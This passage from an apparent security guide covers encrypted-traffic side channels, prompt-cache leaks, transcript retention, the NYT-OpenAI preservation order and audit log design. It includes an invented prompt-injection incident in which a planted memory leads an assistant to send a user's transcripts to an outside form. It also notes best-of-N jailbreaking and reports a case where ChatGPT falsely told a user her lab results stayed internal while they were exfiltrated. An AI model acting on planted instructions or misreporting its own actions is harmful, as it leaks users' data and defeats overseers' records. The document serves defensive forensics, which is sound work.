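Zhang, Wu and colleagues (*NetEcho*, 2025) surveyed the defences that providers had deployed. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots grouped and padded their replies, so an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. Apps that other companies built on the same models usually lacked this protection. Even when these apps received padded replies from the provider, they typically streamed the text to their own users token by token. On a chatbot built on GPT-4o, the researchers identified the correct topic out of ten in 92% of medical conversations and 89% of legal ones.

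They also tried to reconstruct the text and report an average success rate of 95%. However, the questions followed fixed medical and legal templates, and the attacker already had thousands of similar examples. In the medical test, the attack started from examples with a similarity of 0.94 to the victims' questions, and reconstruction raised this to 0.96 at most. The legal replies are stronger evidence, because reconstruction raised their character-level similarity to the originals from 0.42 to 0.86 on the GPT-based chatbot. An attacker who knows the kind of document a service handles may therefore recover much of a reply.

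Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested ten open models on their own server. They identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as summarising or writing code, from reply traffic alone in 67.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Their results confirm that unprotected streaming still leaks information, but do not show whether the repairs at OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI work.

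Assistants that use tools may reveal more because each task produces its own pattern of calls. Pouryousef and colleagues identified, with about 85% accuracy, which of ten tasks a group of agents was working on together. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that an observer can infer a user's occupation from the agents they use.

### Padding, grouping and delays

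The scores in the table are for detectors of the money-laundering topic on GPT-4o mini, before and after each measure.

| Measure | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Hides token lengths but not bursts; score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | More bandwidth; some apps may not accept the changed message format |
| Grouping five tokens | Hides individual lengths and gaps; score fell from 98.2% to 94.8%, with larger gains on most other models | Text appears in jumps |
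| Dummy packets | Partly disguises both size and timing; score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Random delays | Hides timing only | Slower replies |
| Equal packets at a constant rate | Hides most size and timing patterns | More than double the bandwidth |
| Whole reply at once | Hides everything except total length and waiting time | The user sees nothing until the reply is complete |

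Random delays are the weakest defense on their own. For most of the models that McDonald and Bar Or tested, packet sizes alone identified the topic about as well as sizes and timing together.

How well padding works depends on how the provider generates text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that padding would reduce topic identification to about the level of guessing for GPT-4o, but only to between 54% and 78% for systems whose tokens arrive in bursts. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) identified prompts with more than 50% accuracy even when every token was padded to the maximum length, because the number of tokens in each packet still varied.

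Hiding only packet size or only timing still exposes much of the information. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed packet-size measurements from their classifier, its accuracy fell only from 67% to 59%. Removing timing instead left it at 60%. Defences against identifying websites from encrypted traffic have failed in the same way. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes how attackers used timing to defeat fixed-length padding, and packet size and direction to defeat random delays.

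A sensible default is to collect tokens for a short fixed interval, then pad each group to one of a few standard sizes. For medical or legal conversations, an operator might send the whole reply at once and pad that too, since its total length can also reveal information. In tests, Pouryousef and colleagues identified the kind of request from the reply's total volume alone 37% of the time.

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that a system designed for efficiency cannot eliminate leakage. An operator should measure the traffic at the user's device, because an app can undo the provider's protection on the last part of the route. Users can reduce their exposure by avoiding sensitive topics on untrusted networks or using a VPN, as Microsoft advises. A VPN hides which service they use from the local network, but the VPN provider can still observe the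 traffic.

### What a shared prompt cache reveals

Response times can also reveal a user's text to someone with no access to the network path. A model has to process the whole prompt before it replies, and many providers save this work in a prompt cache. When a later prompt begins with the same text, the model can reuse the saved work and start its reply sooner. If all customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guessed text and measure how long the first token takes to arrive. An unusually fast start suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

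*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent long prompts of random letters from one account, then sent prompts with the same beginning from another and compared the response times with those for new text. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI did this for an embedding model, but shared the cache for its chat model GPT-4o mini only within an organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the results.

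The attacker learns only whether a guess was right, and the guess has to match from the first word, so a free-form conversation is hard to guess. A standard form with one unknown field is easier to guess because the attacker can try each likely value.

Per-user caches remove this leak because a request can match only text that the same user sent before. The provider saves less computation because it can no longer reuse text shared by many users.

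A separate cache for each organisation may not be enough, because an operator that serves the public through one provider account counts as one organisation, and all its users share a cache. Gateways raise the same concern, and *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether OpenRouter's shared credentials put all its customers in one cache. An operator can prevent one user's private text from matching another's by inserting a secret random value for each user between the shared system prompt and any private text. The system prompt can still be cached for all users.

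*Mirage* (2026) describes a way to keep a shared cache. The software delays replies to suspected probes so that they seem uncached. It also holds some replies and releases them together, because the order of replies can show which guess matched. Ordinary requests keep most of the cache's speed advantage. However, the protection depends on recognising the probes, so per-user caches are safer for private conversations.

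An operator can check for sharing by using Gu and colleagues' method between two of its own test accounts. The test needs many timings because network delays and server load also affect how quickly a reply starts.

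## Deciding how long to keep transcripts

A thief who gets into a transcript store can copy only what is still there. An operator who deletes old conversations therefore limits the damage from a later break-in, whether the thief uses a stolen password, an injection or an exposed database.

### A simple model of loss

Suppose an assistant handles *v* conversations a day and the operator deletes each one after *T* days, the retention window. A thief has access for *D* days before anyone discovers the theft, a period called the dwell time. On arrival, the thief finds *vT* conversations in storage. Another *v* arrive on each day of the theft, which adds *vD*. The total is

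v(T + D)

The table gives the result for 10,000 conversations a day.

| Retention window | Taken if discovery takes 14 days | Taken if discovery takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| None (T = 0) | 140,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 days | 440,000 | 310,000 |
| 18 months | 5.6 million | 5.5 million |
| Five years | 18.4 million | 18.3 million |

Shortening the retention window from five years to 30 days prevents almost 98% of the loss. Below 30 days, how quickly the operator notices an intruder matters much more than shortening the window further. An operator who stores no transcripts still loses 140,000 conversations if it takes two weeks to notice the intruder.

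The model assumes that traffic is steady, that the service has run for at least *T* days, that no copy of a conversation is kept past the window, and that the thief copies everything in storage and everything that arrives. The figures for T = 0 apply to an intruder who can read conversations as the server processes them, like the attackers Dragos detected. A thief who can read only stored files would get nothing at T = 0. The model counts all stolen conversations equally, even though a diagnosis is still private after five years and a password is probably useless by then.

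Few services keep all conversations for the same length of time, so *T* is the average window across all conversations. A service that keeps 99% of its conversations for 30 days and 1% for two years has an average of 37 days and loses 510,000 conversations. If instead half its users let it keep their conversations for five years and the rest stay at 30 days, the average is about 928 days and the loss is 9.4 million. The exceptions are therefore worth checking before the advertised window when comparing services.

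### What the providers keep

Providers often quote a period of 30 days, but they count it from different moments. In chat products, it usually starts when the user deletes a conversation. For developers, it usually starts when the provider receives the text. The consumer terms below come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google, except that the Claude entry for temporary chats is from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

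| Consumer data | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days | Copies seen by human reviewers stay for up to 3 years |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans, unless flagged | 72 hours |
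| Data used for training or improvement | Chats already separated from the account are exempt from the 30-day deletion | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed it |
| Safety-flagged data | Longer if security or legal duties require | Text for up to 2 years; classifier scores for up to 7 | Longer if security or abuse prevention requires |

Ordinary ChatGPT and Claude chats stay stored until the user deletes them. Archiving a ChatGPT conversation does not schedule it for deletion. Rating an answer can extend how long data is kept. If the answer Dana gave a thumbs-up came from Claude, Anthropic would keep the data associated with her feedback for five years.

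Business customers have more control. OpenAI's *Your data* sets out the terms for its developer interface, or API.

| Service | Ordinary content | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the workspace's administrators choose, then up to 30 days after deletion | Legal and security duties |
| Claude for Work and Enterprise | Until someone deletes it, then up to 30 days | Flagged text for up to 2 years; scores for up to 7 |
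| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days; some features store content until the customer deletes it | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to prevent harm |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days after receipt; longer for storage the customer controls | Flagged text for up to 2 years; scores for up to 7 |

### Exceptions to zero data retention

OpenAI offers zero data retention only to API customers it has approved. It leaves their prompts and replies out of its abuse-monitoring logs and ignores any request from their software to store a response. Several kinds of copy can still exist:

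- The features for saved conversations, files, agents and vector stores keep content until the customer deletes it. A vector store is a retrieval index, so a developer who builds an assistant's long-term memory on one is storing that memory at OpenAI despite the agreement.
- Some working copies last a short time. OpenAI keeps responses generated in the background for about 10 minutes, audio output for an hour and encrypted prompt-cache data for up to 24 hours.
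- If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review.
- Outside tools that receive data, including MCP servers, follow their own retention policies.
- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice. Depending on the arrangement, it then keeps content in encrypted logs that staff cannot normally read, or keeps flagged content that they can.

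Anthropic made a much larger exception on June 9, 2026. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company now keeps prompts and replies for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, even if those customers had zero retention before. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker rewords the same prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in cases such as a safety flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

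Many customers objected to Anthropic's retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted its internal use. In August OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications.

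Willing's headline overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default, including for Claude Fable 5.2, which joined the list in November. OpenAI's alternative also requires storage that the customer controls, so under either system a copy may still exist in a different place. An intruder might find that copy by breaching the customer, but not by breaching the provider. The customer has to add it to its inventory and decide when to delete it.

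### Deleting every copy

When a user deletes a conversation, the app usually hides it immediately. Removing the remaining copies takes longer, and the order of the steps matters.

1. **Block further use.** The software marks the transcript as deleted so that searches and background processes can no longer read it. Otherwise, a process that writes memories from old chats could recreate an entry the operator has just removed.
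2. **Find what came from it.** Every memory, summary and index entry needs the identifier of its source transcript. If a summary draws on several conversations, the software should write it again from the ones that remain, because cutting one conversation's contribution out of finished prose is unreliable.
3. **Clear the index.** The software removes the stored passages as well as their embeddings. Many vector databases at first only mark a record as deleted and erase it during a later clean-up, which the operator has to schedule.
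4. **Delete the files and then the transcript.** Uploads may belong to something other than the chat. ChatGPT keeps a file that someone added to a custom GPT until the GPT's owner deletes the GPT. The transcript goes last because it helps the software find the other copies.
5. **Notify vendors.** Companies that host models, monitor errors or classify conversations need the same instruction, and the operator should record their replies.
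6. **Let backups expire.** Operators rarely edit backups. They can keep a list of deleted identifiers and apply it each time they restore one, or destroy the user's encryption key, as described earlier.

Deleting a transcript does not remove its text from a model that has already trained on it. Anthropic says it will not use a deleted chat in future training, but the chat stays in training runs already under way and in finished models. Google says that deleting Gemini activity does not delete data that connected services such as YouTube have saved under their own policies.

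These delays lengthen *T*. If an operator keeps conversations for 30 days, takes another 30 to delete them and keeps backups for 30 more, some copy exists for 90 days. In the earlier example, a thief who can reach the backups could take 1.04 million conversations, more than twice the 440,000 calculated from the official 30-day period.

### Checking that deletion worked

An error message is weak evidence that data is gone. OpenAI's documentation lists "File not found in workspace" as a possible response to a request for a deleted library file, but the company's backups may hold the file for up to 30 more days.

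An operator can test deletion in its own system with a made-up fact. A tester uploads a document containing the fact, waits for the assistant to form a memory from it, and deletes the conversation. On the day the deletion deadline passes, the tester searches every store in the inventory for the text and the transcript's identifier, since a summary may have reworded the fact. The tester also asks the assistant about the fact in a new session. The operator then restores a backup in an isolated environment and confirms that applying the list of deletions removes the record.

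As a simpler daily check, the operator can look up the date of the oldest record in each store. If that date is outside the retention window, a deletion job has failed or someone has made an exception. This check will miss a memory that received a new date when the software rewrote it, so each memory has to keep the date of its source transcript.

Customers cannot search a provider's servers to check that their transcripts were deleted. They can ask for an independent auditor's report and a written confirmation of deletion, but the confirmation is still only a promise, as Notion learned with Fireworks. Sending the provider less text protects customers more than a deletion clause they cannot check.

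### When a court overrides deletion

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that the companies had copied millions of its articles to build their models. Other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's stored conversations, known as output logs, to show how often it reproduced their work.

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all of these logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI opposed a general order, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. The publishers asked again, and on May 13 Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where a user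 had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. The order did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers, or text that OpenAI had never stored because of a zero-retention agreement. Wang denied OpenAI's first request to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

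OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. In October the company said it would keep some data from April to September in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The order lasted 136 days. In that time, a service that handles 10,000 conversations a day and normally deletes them after 30 days would have accumulated about 1.36 million extra conversations, roughly 4.5 times the 300,000 normally exposed to theft.

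The parties also fought over which logs the publishers could see. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations involving the publishers' work and hand over only those, but Wang ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified logs. Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein rejected OpenAI's argument that disclosure would invade users' privacy. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

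In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Wang also told the parties to agree on how to de-identify these logs and protect users' privacy, according to the order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

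The publishers then accused OpenAI of deleting too much. In a motion for sanctions on July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, and that deletions continued after the preservation order. They also say OpenAI removed so much from the sample of 20 million logs that it became unusable. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case. These are both sides' arguments, not court findings. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that by November 2 the parties were waiting for a summary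 judgment ruling, which could decide the fair-use question without a trial.

Given this case, an operator should tell users that a court can suspend deletion, and should prepare a legal hold before it needs one. A legal hold copies the relevant conversations to a separate encrypted store that only a few named people can open, and it has a review date. A routine policy of keeping transcripts only briefly is generally lawful in the United States, but once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting relevant records.

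### Reasons to keep conversations longer

Abuse detection is the best argument for keeping conversations for a few weeks, because it can also help an operator stop a theft sooner. Willing reports that some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials, which the company said were difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. In the model, an operator that keeps nothing and takes 60 days to notice an intruder loses 600,000 conversations. If keeping 30 days of transcripts let it notice the intruder in 14 days, the loss would fall to 440,000. Keeping an extra day of transcripts reduces the loss only if the operator notices the intruder more than a day sooner as a result. Operators can check how old the transcripts were that staff needed in past investigations. If nobody opened one more than a week old, a 30-day window is hard to justify on these grounds.

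Keeping transcripts much longer is more convenient for users, many of whom use a long-lived assistant because it remembers. But they don't need every conversation equally. An operator can delete chats that nobody has opened for a year, after warning users and letting them mark the ones they want to keep. Keeping a short memory after deleting the transcript preserves some of the benefit, but a thief can steal that memory too.

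After a theft, investigators have to tell users what the thief took, and they may be unable to do so if the operator has already deleted the conversations. Tax, medical or financial rules may also require a business to keep certain records for years, but they don't justify keeping every chat on the same server.

### Storage limitation under the GDPR

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people for "no longer than is necessary" for the purposes for which it processes the data. It may keep data longer for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, with suitable safeguards. The regulation sets no number of days. The organisation has to name a purpose for each kind of record, and the possibility that old chats might be useful one day would not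 be enough. It then has to choose a period that fits the purpose and be able to defend the choice.

Willing writes that Anthropic's retention put some businesses in conflict with GDPR requirements. GDPR's storage limitation principle does not in itself prohibit 30 days of retention for a documented security purpose, though a bank or law firm may have other duties of confidentiality. The principle does make it difficult to justify one long retention period for all data, because a purpose that justifies keeping a login time for a year seldom justifies keeping a medical conversation that long.

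De-identifying a transcript takes it outside the GDPR only if the result is truly anonymous. Removing the account name is not enough to make a transcript like Dana's anonymous.

### Separate windows for text and events

Much of the conflict comes from storing the text of a conversation together with the record of what happened to it. Without including the text, an event record can list the time, account, action, destination and amount of data sent. Investigators can use it to trace an intruder long after the operator has deleted the text.

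The table compares two designs for the service in the earlier example, with a dwell time of 14 days.

| Design | Conversations taken with their text | Conversations for which the thief gets only event records |
|---|---|---|
| Text and events for 12 months | 3.79 million | 0 |
| Text for 30 days, events for 12 months | 440,000 | 3.35 million |

Anthropic already makes a similar distinction, keeping flagged text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. Separate retention periods also make it easier to meet minimum periods for keeping logs, such as the EU AI Act's six months for high-risk systems, without keeping every conversation that long.

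Event records are still personal data when they can be linked to a user. A list of the nights someone opened a mental health assistant is revealing even without the conversations, so these records need their own purpose and deletion date.

The split also limits investigators. If they notice a suspicious event within 30 days, they can place the affected transcripts under the same kind of hold as for a lawsuit. If they notice it later, they may be able to tell Dana which conversations the thief opened and when, but she will have to remember what was in them.

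## Designing logs that can show what left

Once a transcript is gone, investigators can use the remaining event record to answer only the questions its designer planned for. After a theft through an assistant, they need to know what text entered the context window, what stored data the assistant read, what it wrote to memory, what it sent, where the data went, and on whose authority. An audit log is a protected record of these events, and each question determines some of its fields.

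### The fields of an event record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, so that monitoring tools from different vendors can read the same records. Its *Gen AI* lists fields for AI systems that cover models, tools and retrieved documents well, but it has no fields for how far to trust a text, whether the user approved an action or which rule allowed it. An operator has to add those fields.

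| Question | What to record | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| What entered? | Identifier, origin and trust label of each outside text | None for origin or trust |
| What did the assistant read? | Identifiers of the records, files and past chats | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents`, `gen_ai.data_source.id` |
| What did it write to memory? | Operation, store, record and source | `gen_ai.memory.store.id`, `gen_ai.memory.record.id` |
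| What did it send? | Tool, call identifier, number of bytes, protected copy or hash | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| Where did it go? | Final address, and the account or people who can read it | None for a tool's recipients |
| On whose authority? | User, credential, approval and rule | None for approvals or rules |

The memory fields come from Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation for a monitoring product that uses them. According to TrueFoundry, the OpenTelemetry project now keeps its AI conventions in a separate repository and still marks them as in development, so the names may change.

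Every record also needs a time, a user, a session and the model that answered. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the software requested and the one that responded. The difference matters in products like Claude Code, where an older and more easily hijacked model may answer some requests.

For each outbound call, the software should list everything that was in the context window at the time. This list shows which private records the call could have contained and which outside texts could have influenced it. It cannot prove that a particular web page caused the call, because a model's output can depend on anything in its context.

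For each destination, the log should record the full final address or, for a shared document, who could open it when the assistant wrote to it. A domain name alone is not enough, for the same reasons that a list of trusted domains is a weak filter. Full addresses can contain stolen text, so they need the same protection as messages.

The authority field should show whether Dana asked for the action, she approved it in a prompt, or a standing rule allowed it. The log should also record blocked actions, since a failed attempt is often the first sign of an attack. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's June 2026 guide to investigating AI incidents warns about agents that people can use without signing in, because investigators may be unable to link the agents' activity to a named person.

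The same log should cover access that bypasses the assistant, including exports, staff tools and conversations opened in the web app. Otherwise a thief with a stolen login could read the whole history without leaving a record.

### Reconstructing a theft

In this invented incident, Dana asks her assistant to summarise a web page about diets. Three days later, in a new session, she asks for a dinner idea.

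| Line | Time | Session | Recorded by | Event | Source or call | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Nov, 09:12:04 | 41 | Tool gateway | Opens page P7, untrusted | Call C3 | Dana's request |
| 2 | 3 Nov, 09:12:09 | 41 | Memory store | Creates memory M88 | Source: P7 | Automatic saving |
| 3 | 6 Nov, 18:30:11 | 52 | Memory store | Loads M88 | Start of session | Memory setting |
| 4 | 6 Nov, 18:30:40 | 52 | History search | Retrieves transcripts T12 and T19 | Call C8; context: M88 | History setting |
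| 5 | 6 Nov, 18:30:52 | 52 | Tool gateway | Passes 2,140 bytes to a web-form tool | Call C9; context: M88, T12, T19 | Rule R3, no approval |
| 6 | 6 Nov, 18:30:53 | 52 | Network proxy | Sends 2,312 bytes to an outside form | Call C9 | Rule R3 |
| 7 | 6 Nov, 18:31:20 | 52 | Tool gateway | Blocks 9,800 bytes to the same form | Call C10; context: M88, T12, T19 | Rule R5, size limit |
| 8 | 6 Nov, 18:31:41 | 52 | Memory store | Deletes M88 | Call C11 | Automatic deletion |

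The size limit in line 7 raises an alert. The investigator searches for the same destination and finds that an earlier request got through in line 6. Its call identifier leads to line 5, which shows that two of Dana's transcripts were in the context window, including T19, the conversation about her blood test. M88 was also there, and line 2 shows that it came from the web page. The investigator can now look for other victims by searching every user's records for P7 and the form's address.

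Without the source in line 2, the reconstruction fails. Session 52 contains no web page or email, so the records would show only an assistant that read its own memory and then filled in a form. The investigator might conclude that the model made a mistake, or assume that Dana asked for it. No one would discover the page, and the assistant would keep saving memories from it for other users.

Without the call identifier, the investigator could not tell which request carried Dana's data, because the network proxy on a busy service may send thousands of requests a minute.

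The complete log shows that up to 2,140 bytes of content went to the form and which transcripts the content could have come from, but not which words it contained. Identifying the words requires some record of the content.

### Where the records should come from

The model's account of what left can be false, so it cannot replace these records. In Check Point Research's medical demonstration, which used a flaw in the code sandbox, ChatGPT told the user that the lab results were only in a secure internal location while the attacker's server was receiving details from them.

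A full transcript would also have had gaps, because the results of the commands Check Point ran in the sandbox never appeared in the conversation.

The records should therefore come from software that the model cannot control. A tool gateway, a program that every tool call passes through, can record the user, the session and the contents of the context window, but it cannot record traffic that bypasses it. In the Check Point case, a gateway could have logged that the assistant ran some code, but only the name-lookup service could have logged the data leaving. An operator needs both records, linked by the call identifier.

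A request from the sandbox that appears in the network log but matches no entry in the tool-call log means that either an unknown channel is open or a component is failing to log. A company that uses someone else's assistant may be unable to compare the two logs, because requests from the provider's servers never cross the company's network.

Ordinary monitoring often keeps only a sample of activity to save money, which is adequate for measuring speed but not for investigating a theft. If the software kept a random tenth of sessions, the chance of keeping both of Dana's would be one in a hundred. Security records need to be collected separately, without sampling.

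The gateway should also write each record before it releases the request, and hold the request if the write fails. A logging failure can then stop the assistant from working. An operator might accept that for outbound actions in sessions that contain private data, and let harmless actions continue.

### Avoiding a second transcript store

A log that records everything in order to show what left is another copy of the private conversations, often in a system that more people can open. OpenTelemetry warns that the fields for messages are likely to contain personal data, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that software should not capture instructions, messages and replies by default. For live services that need this content, it recommends storing it elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the log.

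Logging changes to an assistant's memory can easily create another copy of the user's data. Latitude's product saves the full new text of a memory each time the assistant changes it. In Dana's case, the log would keep the planted instruction, which an investigator would need, after the assistant had deleted it. It would also keep a health note that Dana had deleted herself, unless the operator's deletion process covered the log.

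There are several ways to record content, and they differ in what they offer an investigator and a thief.

| Method | What an investigator can learn | What a thief gets from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | Exactly what left | The same text |
| Redaction | The general nature of what left | Whatever the redaction missed |
| Keyed hashes | Whether a particular known value left | Almost nothing without the key |
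| Encrypted content, two-person access | Exactly what left, after approval | Unreadable text |

Redaction leaves in whatever its detector misses, which was a lot in Li and Xu's study, so a redacted log should still be treated as private.

A hash function turns any text into a short fixed-length value, called a digest, that nobody can directly reverse. The same text always gives the same digest, so an investigator can hash a known value and look for a match in the log to check whether it left. A thief who has the log can also hash guesses until one matches. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and an ordinary laptop can hash all of them within seconds. A date of birth in the past century has about 36,500, and a list of common diagnoses would be shorter still. Adding a different random value to each text before hashing, known as salting, stops the thief from reusing work between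 records. But if the log stores the random value beside the digest, the thief can still try every possibility for each record.

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so a thief who has only the log cannot test guesses. The key belongs in a separate service that limits how many values anyone can check, since an intruder who could query it freely could use it to test guesses.

Keyed hashes also match only exact text, so they miss reworded information. The software has to hash each sensitive value separately, because the digest of a whole message will not match the digest of a phone number inside it. If the operator uses one key for everyone, identical values produce identical digests, so the log reveals which users share a diagnosis. Giving each user a separate key prevents this, but the operator then has to repeat each search for every user.

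Encrypted content gives a complete answer when an investigator needs one. Two-person access means that neither of two named people can open it alone. One way to arrange this is to split the encryption key *k* into two parts. The software picks a random value *a* of the same length and calculates

b = k ⊕ a

where ⊕ compares the two values bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. One person holds *a* and the other holds *b*. Either part alone is a random string that reveals nothing about the key, while combining them as a ⊕ b recovers it. A key service can enforce the same rule by waiting for two approvals, which makes it easier to replace someone who leaves. Two people can still collude, or approve each other's requests without much thought, so each opening needs its own log entry and a stated reason.

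A sensible design keeps event records without text for the long term, adds keyed hashes of passwords and other values worth searching for, and stores an encrypted copy of what the assistant sent for a short period. The assistant usually sends much less than it reads. If it sends private data to an outside tool in 5% of a service's 10,000 daily conversations, 30 days of encrypted copies would cover 15,000 conversations, compared with 300,000 for full transcripts.

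### Detecting changes to the log

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the previous digest in each new one:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

H is a hash function, h_i is the digest stored with record i, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first record uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous digest. If someone changes line 5 of the example, h_5 no longer matches its record. Recalculating h_5 makes h_6 wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

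An intruder who controls the log server can recalculate the whole chain, because the hash function is public. The operator therefore needs to send regular checkpoints (the latest digest and the number of records) to a system the intruder cannot change, such as a separate cloud account or a customer's own server. A rewritten chain will not match the earlier checkpoints.

A checkpoint protects only the records logged before it. If the operator sends one every hour, an intruder who took over the log server at 18:45 could delete lines 3 to 8 before the 19:00 checkpoint, and the chain would still look intact. More frequent checkpoints shorten this gap. Copying the records to a second system as they arrive is better, because a checkpoint can reveal a deletion but cannot restore the missing records.

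A hash chain also cannot show that a record is false, that the software failed to record an event, or that someone has read or copied the log. Regular "still running" entries from each component reveal when one stops logging altogether, but not when it logs most events and omits a few.

The chain can still allow deletion. When old records expire, the operator keeps the digest of the last expired record as the starting point for the rest. If the chained record contains only a digest of the *encrypted* content, the operator can destroy the content and its key without breaking the chain. A plain digest of the original text would again let someone test guesses about what the text said.

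### What OpenAI and Microsoft record

OpenAI's Compliance Platform lets ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers download their workspace records. In December 2025, OpenAI added log files that arrive within minutes and that nobody can alter after publication. They include logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex use. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, which documents a tool for copying these logs, also lists conversation messages, apps, app authorisations, custom agents and a table for memory. OpenAI says the platform shows which apps people used, what data they shared and which sources they connected.

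OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, so customers who want them for longer have to download them continuously. If a customer who has never exported them discovers a theft 60 days after it began, the logs from the first 30 days are gone. An export can also stop unnoticed. In March 2026 OpenAI introduced a new conversation log and scheduled the old route for removal on June 5. A customer who missed the change could have lost that feed, so an operator should set an alert for any log that stops arriving.

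The platform also needs protection because it supplies conversation messages and lets customers delete items. Someone who stole a credential with enough access could copy a whole workspace's history without using the assistant. OpenAI logs requests to the platform.

Developers who build their own assistant on OpenAI's models get much less. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* explains that the developer audit log records changes to users, projects, keys and settings, but not the content of requests and replies. OpenAI doesn't guarantee how long it will keep these records. Developers have to build the event log described above themselves.

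Microsoft's compliance service, Purview, records Copilot activity automatically for organisations that have auditing on. According to Microsoft, a record can include the user, the time, the app, the plugins, and each file or email that Copilot accessed. For each file or email, it can also include the sensitivity label, whether Copilot read or changed it, whether a policy blocked access, and whether Microsoft's software detected an injection in it. The injection result is especially useful because it identifies the source of the hostile text. However, the common fields that Microsoft lists don't include one specifically for the outside server that received data or for the amount sent. Rehberger found that memory actions were absent from the audit log, so line 2 of the example would be blank.

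Purview's audit log identifies messages without storing their full text. According to Microsoft, investigators with the right permissions can look up prompts and replies in another part of Purview. OpenTelemetry recommends a similar separation.

A log can also be wrong without anyone knowing. On July 4, 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman was trying to generate log entries to test a product at his company, Pistachio, when he noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had opened it. His Pistachio article *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how a small change in the way a user asked for the summary reliably kept the access out of the log. An employee could have used this to read files undetected, or triggered it by accident.

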